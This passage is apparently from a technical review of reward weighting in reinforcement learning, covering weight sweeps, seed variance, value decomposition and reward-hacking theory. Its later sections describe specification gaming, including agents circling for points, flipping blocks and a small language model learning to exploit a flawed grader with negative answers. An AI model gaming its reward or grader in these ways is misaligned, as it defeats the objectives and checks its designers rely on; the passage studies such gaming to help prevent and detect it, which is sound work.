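| Low safety | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 78% | −3.8 | −4.6% |
| High safety | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 65% | −16.8 | −20.5% |
| Low progress | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 59% | −22.8 | −27.9% |
| High progress | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 73% | −8.8 | −10.8% |
| Low auxiliary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% | −43.8 | −53.5% |
| High auxiliary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 66% | −15.8 | −19.3% |

Halving the auxiliary weight lowered the success rate by far the most. The drop was about as large as when the original policy was tested on a road with 20 per cent less friction, where its success rate was 37 per cent.

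The auxiliary term can change the reward at each step as much as the safety term, which Lee and Kong gave two-thirds of the total weight because the task is safety-critical. The auxiliary term contains four scores, so at a weight of 0.2 it can add or subtract up to 0.8 per step, the same as the safety term at a weight of 0.8. Progress adds only about 0.19 per step at the car's initial speed. The auxiliary term is also the only one that directly rewards the car at each step for reducing its slip angle.

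Range can't be the whole explanation, because halving the safety weight removed just as much range but had little effect. The collision penalty of 50 may have compensated for the lower weight.

Raising the auxiliary weight also hurt performance, which Lee and Kong attribute to the term restricting corrective steering. Their formula supports this explanation, since steering at the maximum speed of 700 degrees per second instead of holding the wheel still lowers the reward by about 0.32 per step at the original weight and 0.48 at the higher one.

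The original policy also had almost no room to improve. In 87 of its 91 failures, obstacles completely blocked the direction in which the car was skidding, so no controller could have avoided a collision. The highest possible success rate in that test was therefore about 83 per cent, so it isn't surprising that every change to the weights lowered the score.

The steps are also unequal as ratios, since halving a weight changes it by a factor of 2 and raising it by half changes it by a factor of 1.5. This may partly explain why the low settings did worse than the high ones for progress and the auxiliary term.

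With 100 test episodes, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 9 or 10 points from the original policy. The results for low safety and high progress are within that range, and the other four are outside it. This range accounts only for chance in the test episodes. Lee and Kong don't state how many agents they trained at each setting, and training may add much more variation.

### A sweep on a simulated arm

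The arm study by Selder and colleagues gave a very different result. Their agents controlled a simulated arm in three main tasks: pressing whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, holding a fingertip inside a target for half a second, and following a moving target. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework used for these tasks trains its agents with PPO.

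Without an effort penalty, agents pressed buttons successfully across wide ranges of the bonus and distance weights, but they differed in training time and technique, which the success rate doesn't measure. Training took about 12 million steps to converge with a bonus of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. With low distance weights, the arm tapped buttons with the back of its hand and often needed several attempts.

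Behaviour also changed sharply just below the safe range of bonus weights. At a weight of 0.25, the finger typically approached the button without pressing it, while at 0.5 it succeeded every time with most reward functions. This is possibly because a successful press starts the next trial, which brings a new distance penalty, and the bonus has to outweigh that penalty.

A designer who started with a bonus of 8 could halve or double it without harm, but one who started at 0.5 and halved it would conclude that the task was extremely sensitive to the bonus. So a sweep of 50 per cent either way measures sensitivity only near the starting weights, and the same task can be robust at other weights.

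Effort was the main exception, since large effort weights made the arm fail. Of the effort formulas, penalising only the squared muscle signals worked over the widest range of weights. Adding a penalty for joint acceleration or for changes in torque made the arm more likely to fail when the distance weight was low.

*What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 60 policies, found that behaviour was also sensitive to the coefficients inside the effort term. When the researchers raised the coefficient on joint acceleration, the arm kept its hand near the middle of the four buttons and could press only one of them. A sweep over the main weights would miss this, because those weights stayed the same.

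### Why the car was more sensitive than the arm

| | Skidding car | Simulated arm, button pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SAC with imitation of human driving | PPO |
| Weight range | 0.5 to 1.5 times the original | 0.25 to 100 for bonus, 0.1 to 10 for distance, 0.05 to 20 for effort |
| Agents per setting | Not stated | Seven at first, fewer in some later conditions |
| Effect of a mistake | Often ends the episode | The arm can try again within four seconds |

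The most likely explanation is how much the reward terms conflict. For the arm, the distance and bonus terms both reward moving to the right button and pressing it, so their ratio has little effect on the best policy. The effort term penalises movement, and its weight did matter. The car's reward terms conflict throughout. For example, swerving keeps the car away from obstacles but requires fast steering and takes the car out of its lane.

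The car also has less chance to recover from a mistake. An arm that misses a button loses about a second, while a car that steers the wrong way may spin. A small change in the car's policy can therefore have a large effect on its success rate.

The algorithm may have contributed too. Lee and Kong's controller learns partly from 200 imperfect demonstrations by a human driver. It imitates a demonstrated action only when its critic gives that action a higher value than the policy's own choice. It also adds its own episodes to the demonstrations when their total reward is above the demonstrations' average. Changing a weight therefore also changes what the controller imitates. Plain SAC, which succeeded in 19 per cent of episodes with the original weights, might respond differently to the same changes.

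To separate these explanations, researchers could train both algorithms on both tasks with the same weight changes and number of seeds. Others have already used SAC to control a simulated arm, so at least half of the experiment should be practical. Until someone does this, the two sweeps aren't good evidence that SAC is more sensitive to weights than PPO.

### Variation with the weights unchanged

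Agents trained on identical rewards can differ so much that their reward weights seem to have been changed. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and changed only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The curves looked very different, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference.

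That result was a false alarm, since the settings were the same. The test covered the whole of training, and neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent, so a few runs can look like hundreds of observations. A designer comparing weights should therefore reduce each run to one number before testing for a difference.

The amount of variation depends on the task. Henderson and colleagues report an average return for PPO of 3,043 on HalfCheetah, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,920 to 4,165. On Hopper, the average was 2,715 and the interval was narrower, from 2,589 to 2,847. A weight change that lowered the return by 10 per cent might be visible on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

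Results can also change from one update to the next within a single run. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) examined 600 policies saved during training with SAC, PPO and TD3, another actor-critic method. For each policy, they tried 1,000 different single updates and tested every resulting policy in a simulator with no randomness. For some policies, up to roughly 10 per cent of the updates reduced the return to less than half its typical value.

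These failures were usually sudden. In a simulated two-legged walker, a successful policy and a failing one earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one stumbled and the episode ended. Both policies had the same reward function, but a tiny change in the policy was enough to make a precarious gait fail.

Policies with similar returns also differed in how stable they were, which a designer who looked only at the average return would miss. On Hopper, Rahn and colleagues found one policy with a fast, curved gait that often failed after an update, and another with an upright gait that could be slower but was very stable.

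They also found a way to make a policy more stable without changing the reward. Before accepting an update, they tested how policies near the new one performed and rejected the update if the worst results became noticeably worse. After 40 updates, this had reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary TD3 had.

### How many runs a sweep needs

Three sources of variation add up in a sweep: the seed, the moment at which training stops, and luck in the test episodes. If the designer trains n agents per setting, saves k policies from each and tests every one on m episodes, the variance of the average is approximately

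σ²(seed)/n + σ²(update)/(nk) + σ²(episode)/(nkm)

Each σ is the standard deviation from one source. The formula treats the saved policies as independent, so they shouldn't come from points too close together in training.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true success rate is 80 per cent, and that success rates vary by 10 percentage points between seeds and by 6 between saved policies.

| Testing plan for each setting | Standard deviation of the average | Difference between settings that would stand out |
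|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 1 policy, 100 episodes | 12.3 points | About 35 points |
| 1 agent, 1 policy, 1,000 episodes | 11.7 points | About 33 points |
| 1 agent, 5 policies, 100 episodes each | 10.5 points | About 30 points |
| 10 agents, 1 policy each, 100 episodes each | 3.9 points | About 11 points |
| 10 agents, 5 policies each, 20 episodes per policy | 3.5 points | About 10 points |

Training more agents helps far more than running extra test episodes on a single agent. If the skidding car's results varied this much and Lee and Kong trained one agent per setting, only the drop of 43.8 points from halving the auxiliary weight would stand out. The actual variation could be smaller, and then more of the table would be reliable. Some researchers acknowledge this problem in their own results. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026), for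 example, calls the single-seed results in its sweep "suggestive rather than definitive".

Testing many settings also produces false alarms. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent. A designer who finds one surprising result among many should repeat that setting with new seeds before trying to explain it.

Testing every policy in the same situations is an easy way to reduce noise. Selder and colleagues, for example, gave all their policies the same sequence of targets.

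Training speed often limits how many agents can be trained. On one modern graphics card, Bhattarai and colleagues needed an average of 6.9 hours to train an arm on the earlier framework's pointing task. Training on their close copy of the task took about 10 minutes, mainly because it runs thousands of simulations in parallel on the card, though it also gives the agent the target's position directly instead of an image. A sweep of seven settings with ten agents each would take about 20 days on the original task and 12 hours on the copy.

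### Telling weight effects from training noise

An average over several runs can hide what individual robots learned. Suppose ten robots train at a jerk weight of 0.6, where the fast gait A and the smooth gait B are tied. If five learn each gait, the average progress is 8.5 and the average jerk is 5.5, although no robot walks that way. If nine out of ten learn B at a weight of 0.7 and nine out of ten learn A at 0.5, the weight clearly affects which gait the robots learn, even though the seed determines what any one robot learns at 0.6.

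Unusually large variation between seeds can therefore be a sign of a nearby switch point. The arm study may contain an example. With the effort formula that penalises changes in torque, results varied much more than usual at a distance weight of 0.2. Low distance weights could make that version fail, so the variation may have come from a mixture of successful and failed runs.

A second check is to score every trained policy under every set of weights, using its component returns. Suppose a robot trained at a jerk weight of 0.5 learns policy B, and another trained at 0.4 learns policy A. At a weight of 0.5, B scores 5.5 and A would score 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. The first robot therefore learned B because its training missed a better policy, not because of the jerk weight. With SAC, this comparison is fair if both policies have the same average entropy. Otherwise the designer should add α × entropy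 to both scores.

The same calculation would help explain the skidding car. If the original policy scored higher than the new one under the halved auxiliary weight, training had failed to find the best policy, and longer training or another seed might fix it. If the new policy scored higher, the reward itself favoured it over a policy that succeeds more often. Lee and Kong report only success rates for these policies, so either explanation is possible.

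Raising the weight on a term can't lower the best policy's component return on that term (see the section on switch points). If the trained agents' average component return over many seeds does fall, training is the likely cause.

### Measuring each term's influence with SAC-D

A sweep shows whether behaviour changes, but not which reward term is driving a particular decision. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAC-D (D for decomposition), a version of SAC developed to identify that term.

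An ordinary critic predicts one number, the total future reward. SAC-D's critic makes a separate prediction for each reward term and another for the entropy bonus. It learns in three steps:

1. Store the reward from each term separately.
2. For each term i, move the prediction Qᵢ(s, a) towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy chooses in the next state.
3. Multiply the predictions by their weights, add them up, and use the total to train the policy as in ordinary SAC.

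SAC-D still trains the policy to maximize the same weighted sum, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But learning many predictions is harder than learning one, and the simplest version of SAC-D did worse than SAC on a set of eight tasks.

MacGlashan and colleagues took all the predictions from whichever of SAC's two critics had the lower total. They also used CAGrad, a method that limits how much learning one prediction interferes with learning the others. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC on average.

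The separate predictions make it possible to calculate each term's influence, which is how much the next change to the agent's action depends on that term. The policy moves its action in the direction in which Q rises fastest. Influence compares this movement with and without term i:

influence of term i = λ × ‖∇Q − ∇(Q − wᵢQᵢ)‖ = λ × |wᵢ| × ‖∇Qᵢ‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and λ is a step size. The parts of Q that don't involve term i cancel, so a term's influence is its weight times the steepness of its own prediction. Dividing that influence by the sum of all the terms' influences gives the term's share, and λ cancels.

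Suppose a walking robot has these predictions in one state:

| Term | Weight | Predicted value | Slope | Weight × slope | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 57% |
| Jerk | 0.5 | −4 | 3 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Survival | 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The survival reward contributes 50 to the total, far more than the other terms, but it doesn't affect which action the robot chooses because the expected amount is the same whatever the robot does next.

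On Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged the shares over ten training runs. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity had a large influence throughout training, which they thought might mean the agent relied on them too much. The landing reward had almost no influence early on, presumably because the agent rarely landed. Several other terms never had much influence, which suggests that a designer could remove them or should increase their weights.

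The measure was more directly useful for a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The learned value estimates predicted almost no forward progress, and the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the fall penalty to 0.01 of its normal weight, then raised it back to normal during training. Across ten runs, this clearly increased early progress. They made the change to show how the diagnosis works, and SAC-D eventually learned a good policy without it.

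A reward term can be necessary even if its average influence is low. In one episode with a trained robot, forward progress had the most influence almost everywhere, but the fall penalty dominated at the edge of a pit, where the robot was in danger. Averaging over the episode would make the penalty look unimportant. Designers should therefore look at a term's influence over time before removing it.

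The predictions can also be wrong. On Lunar Lander, the agent sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash term, which can only be zero or negative. Its predictions for the landing reward were also poor just after touchdown, because the simulator waits many steps before giving the reward and the agent couldn't tell how many had passed. MacGlashan and colleagues found the landing problem by comparing each prediction with the component return the agent received.

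For algorithms without a suitable critic, such as PPO, a designer can still log the component returns during training. Bhattarai and colleagues plot them for each arm and look for two common patterns. The effort term dominates if the arm keeps its effort low and ignores the target, and the distance term dominates if the arm moves erratically to reach the target sooner.

Neither method can replace a sweep, because both describe only the policy that the agent has learned. If a robot has learned gait B, we can calculate from its component values that B would score 5.5 at a jerk weight of 0.5. We can't tell from them that retraining at that weight could produce gait A, which would score 6.

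## When a wrong weight produces specification gaming

If an agent games its reward because a weight is wrong, changing that one number may be enough to fix it. But if a term is missing or measures the wrong thing, no choice of weights will help, and the designer has to rewrite the reward.

### A test for a wrong weight

To tell these apart, the designer can ask whether any weights on the existing terms would make the intended behaviour best:

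1. Record the component returns of the gaming policy and of the intended behaviour. If no agent has learned the intended behaviour, a hand-written controller or a human demonstration will do.
2. Score both under the current weights. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the reward already favours it over the gaming policy, and the fault is in training.
3. Otherwise, look for weights under which the intended behaviour beats every other policy on record.
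4. If such weights exist, retrain with them and repeat the test on the new agent.

In step 3, the weights have to satisfy one inequality for each rival policy:

w₁(J₁ − J₁′) + w₂(J₂ − J₂′) + … + wₙ(Jₙ − Jₙ′) > 0

Here J₁, J₂, … are the component returns of the intended behaviour, and J₁′, J₂′, … are those of the rival. Each weight must keep its sign so that a penalty doesn't become a reward. The designer can solve the inequalities by hand when there are two or three terms. With more terms, a linear-programming solver can find suitable weights or show that none exist.

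The delivery robot crashed on purpose because its reward had a wrong weight, and raising the crash penalty from 10 to 40 made crossing the corridor the best option. Suppose instead that the walking robot's smooth gait, B, drags its feet. B has a progress of 7 and a jerk of 3, while a version that lifts the feet has a progress of 6.8 and a jerk of 3.2. B is better on both terms, so it earns a higher reward at every weight, and the designer needs to add a term for wear.

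If no weight satisfies all the inequalities, recording more policies won't change that, because it can only add inequalities. This doesn't always mean that the reward is missing a term, since a good compromise can also be a policy that no weight selects. A weight that does satisfy them all may still fail later, because the next agent may find a way to game the reward that isn't on the list.

### Three cases

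OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed this score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead went round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

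This reward has only one term, so circling earns more than racing at any positive weight. The reward lacks a term for finishing.

Adding a finishing bonus would give the designer a weight to choose. Suppose each target is worth one point, and the boat hits 20 targets if it races and 100 if it circles for the same time. Circling would still be best with any bonus below 80. A missing term is therefore the extreme case of a wrong weight, with the weight at zero. DeepMind (2020) describes the same agent in a way closer to the version with a bonus, with finishing as the goal and the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

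In another case from DeepMind, an agent had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the red block upside down. If the blocks are the same size, flipping the red block raises that face about as high as stacking it does, and flipping is easier. A larger weight on height would only increase the reward for both. The term measures the wrong thing, so the designer has to replace it with one that checks where the block is.

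*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a theoretical case in which the weight is at fault. An agent can reach a final goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward also gives M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way, which has no value in itself. This is small beside M, but an agent that stays at the stepping stone receives it on every step. If a full trip to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps making the trip averages only about M/1,000 per step, a fiftieth as much. Cutting the stepping-stone reward to zero makes the final goal the best option again, so this proxy meets the test for a wrong weight.

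### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied these faults experimentally. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies and measured the true reward that each agent earned. They used four simulated environments:

- In traffic control, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. The cars are either merging onto a highway or passing through a bottleneck that narrows from four lanes to one.
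- In the COVID task, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day, in a population based on Austin, Texas.
- In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane along a river.
- In glucose control, the agent doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) sorts errors in proxy rewards into three kinds. In a misweighting, only the relative weights are wrong. An ontological error measures a concept with the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as highways but not local streets.

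The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The last two columns of this table show whether larger networks earned less true reward, and whether the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

| Environment | Algorithm | Kind of error | Proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | PPO | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too low | No | No |
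| Traffic | PPO | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too low | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | PPO | Ontological | Speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | PPO | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | PPO | Misweighting | Health cost too low | No | No |
| COVID | PPO | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | IMPALA | Misweighting | Weight on smooth movement too low | No | No |
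| Riverraid | IMPALA | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | SAC | Ontological | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

(IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.)

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five proxies. The researchers chose the size of each error, so this doesn't show that wrong weights are usually safe. A lower acceleration penalty, for instance, might have done more damage. The categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as ontological, but leaving it out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

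In the merging-traffic example, behaviour changed suddenly as the agents' networks got larger. With speed as the proxy, agents with small networks let their car join the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commuting time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck. Reweighting the proxy probably couldn't have fixed this, because its other term penalises acceleration, and a stationary car does well on that too.

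In the COVID task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the proxy didn't measure.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably catch a bad one. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 episodes and found that agents often gamed proxies with a strong positive correlation. Only the speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation.

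### How far these results go

Another result in the same study suggests that at least one of the misweightings marked "No" in the main table, meaning no drop in true reward, was harmful. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell. The table may mark this proxy "No" because it records only the effect of network size.

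For the second result, one of the researchers compared the true rewards of ten policies trained on the misweighted proxy for merging traffic, presumably the one with the low acceleration penalty, and labelled seven of them as problematic. Both findings can be right, since a proxy can produce poor policies at every network size even if larger networks don't make them worse.

The study also provides almost no evidence about wrong weights in soft actor-critic (SAC), which Pan and colleagues used only for glucose control. In that task, the proxy replaced the cost of treatment with a measure of health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Whether that counts as gaming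 depends on the patient, since someone who can easily afford insulin might prefer the proxy to the "true" reward.

### Detecting a gamed reward

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise a problematic policy without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared the policy's action probabilities in the same situations with those of a trusted policy, whose behaviour was acceptable but not outstanding. It then took either the average or the range of the differences over an episode.

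They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
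| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The averages worked best on the two misweighted tasks, but these had very few policies. The merge task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. The detector ranked 17 of these correctly, or 81.0 per cent. On the bottleneck task, it ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly. One more mistake would have lowered the merge score by about 5 points and the bottleneck score by about 4.

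Every detector also scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector suits a new problem. A high anomaly score shows only that a policy is unusual. The designer still has to watch the agent and compare component returns to find out whether a weight caused the behaviour.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe no matter how hard an agent optimises it. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never lower the score on the true reward.

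One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives each room a value, and the proxy weights them differently:

| True values | Proxy weights | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen never outweighs a room that the proxy counts |
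| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |

So a proxy can have inaccurate weights, or even omit a term, and still be safe, but only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. In the first row, always cleaning the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen 90 per cent of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable.

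Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is short if the agent may also choose one policy at random and follow it for the whole episode:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best for both, and some policy is worst for both.
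2. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any third policy earns the same true return as the mixture at some λ = a, and the same proxy return as the mixture at some λ = b.
3. If a and b differ, take the mixture halfway between them. It beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
4. Therefore a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

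The result also holds for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, though the proof is different. It still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies.

Almost any error in the ratios between reward weights makes a proxy reward hackable. The exceptions are errors in the weights of terms that the agent can't trade off against each other, such as a penalty that every policy incurs equally.

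The definition doesn't take into account how much of the true score is lost, though. In the four-policy example, using a jerk weight of 0.65 instead of 0.55 makes the proxy hackable, although the mistake lowers the true score by only about 4 per cent. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

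According to a second theorem, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line when each is described by how often it takes each action in each state. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that isn't constant can only agree with the true reward or reverse it.

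*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would call a failure. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns a lower true reward than the base policy. Whether learning B at the wrong weight counts as hacking therefore depends on the base policy. B scores 5.35, so it isn't hacking relative to a robot standing still, which scores 0, but it is relative to A, which scores higher than B.

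### Omitted terms

When a proxy leaves out something that matters, the damage depends on how much the agent can gain by sacrificing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this as a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100.

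Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total value of 16. The system can first raise revenue and engagement to 5 without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 20 and uses up the resources. After that, it can improve the proxy only by lowering diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the proxy rose throughout.

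We can extend the example by giving the omitted attributes a small weight instead of none. With this resource limit, each attribute ends up in proportion to its weight:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

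Halving the correct weight loses 5 per cent of the achievable value, while omitting the terms loses 29 per cent. A rough weight on a term that matters can therefore be much better than no term. But a weight of 0.1 is too low, because it leaves the total below its starting value of 16.

Here the damage stops at 14.1, because pushing an attribute below zero would free no more resources. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees some resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

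They also give exact conditions for the loss to be unlimited. First, the possible states that reach any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total value below any level the designer names.

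The model assumes that more of every attribute is always better, that all attributes draw on the same resources, and that optimisation never stops early. A robot that gets no reward for keeping quiet won't necessarily become as loud as possible, because noise may not help it walk.

One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. Another is to update the proxy as the situation changes, so that it always contains the attributes where a unit of resources adds the most value. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right pair at the start, because they are low and take few resources to raise. Once all four attributes reach 5, a unit of resources adds the same value whichever attribute it goes to, and the designer should stop the system. This second remedy works only if the agent takes no more than it needs from other attributes and the designer can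 react before the agent goes too far.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

The recommendation system's total value and the true reward in the misweighted Riverraid game both rose before they fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically.

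A policy can be described by its discounted count of how often it takes each action in each state. These counts are the coordinates of a point, and in a finite problem the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return grows the further its point lies in that direction.

If training starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's direction, the true return rises as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it moves along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy. Moving in that direction can lower the true return. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes this less likely.

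Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward harder first raises the true return and then lowers it. They generated many small problems, such as grid worlds and random networks of states, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the rate for real proxies could be quite different.

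One of their two ways of optimising harder was to lower the temperature on an entropy bonus like SAC's. Raising the reward scale in SAC at a fixed temperature therefore also pushes harder on any error in the weights. A designer who raises the scale to get more precise behaviour should check the true objective again. (They solved their problems exactly, so the result may not carry over to neural networks unchanged.)

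Their early-stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Before each update, it compares

(gain in proxy return) / (distance the policy moves)

with sin θ times the fastest possible rate of gain, which is the rate when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. Training stops when the gain falls below that threshold. Beyond this point, at least one true reward within the angle θ would get worse.

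For example, suppose the true reward has two equally weighted terms that are equally long and at right angles in this space. If the proxy halves one weight, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 18 degrees, and training should stop once the rate of gain drops below 32 per cent of its maximum. If the proxy omits that term, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold rises to 71 per cent, so training on this less accurate proxy should stop sooner.

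The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. It gave up this much because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ, not only the actual one. It also gives no guarantee if the true angle is larger than θ. A designer who doesn't know the right weights may find it hard to set θ, although a limited number of expert judgements could provide an estimate.

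### Weights and gaming in current language models

Experiments from 2026 vary the reward weights directly and measure gaming in language models. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems using two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for giving a negative number as the final answer. The second reward imitates a flaw in an automatic grader, since only about 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative.

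At every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, the model trained on the flawed reward eventually gave negative answers almost all the time. Its rate of correct answers fell to 2 or 3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed the collapse.

We can apply step 2 of the test to these figures. The model trained only on correctness gave negative answers 3.6 per cent of the time. Here is what it and a model that always answers with a negative number would score, if the two weights add up to 1:

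| Weight on negative answers | Trained on correctness | Always negative | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.51 | Always negative |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.22 | Trained on correctness |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Trained on correctness |

The reward switches from favouring the honest model to favouring gaming at a weight of about 0.23, so at 0.5 it favours gaming. At 0.1 it favours the honest model by more than two to one, yet training still ended in gaming, so the weight alone can't explain the result.

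Li, Woo and colleagues trace the problem to the learning algorithm, GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. On questions that the model can't yet solve, this division cancels the weight. Suppose that none of eight answers to a hard question is correct and one is negative. With a weight of 0.1, the negative answer gets an adjusted reward of (0.1 − 0.0125)/0.033, or about 2.65, the same as it gets with a weight of 0.5.

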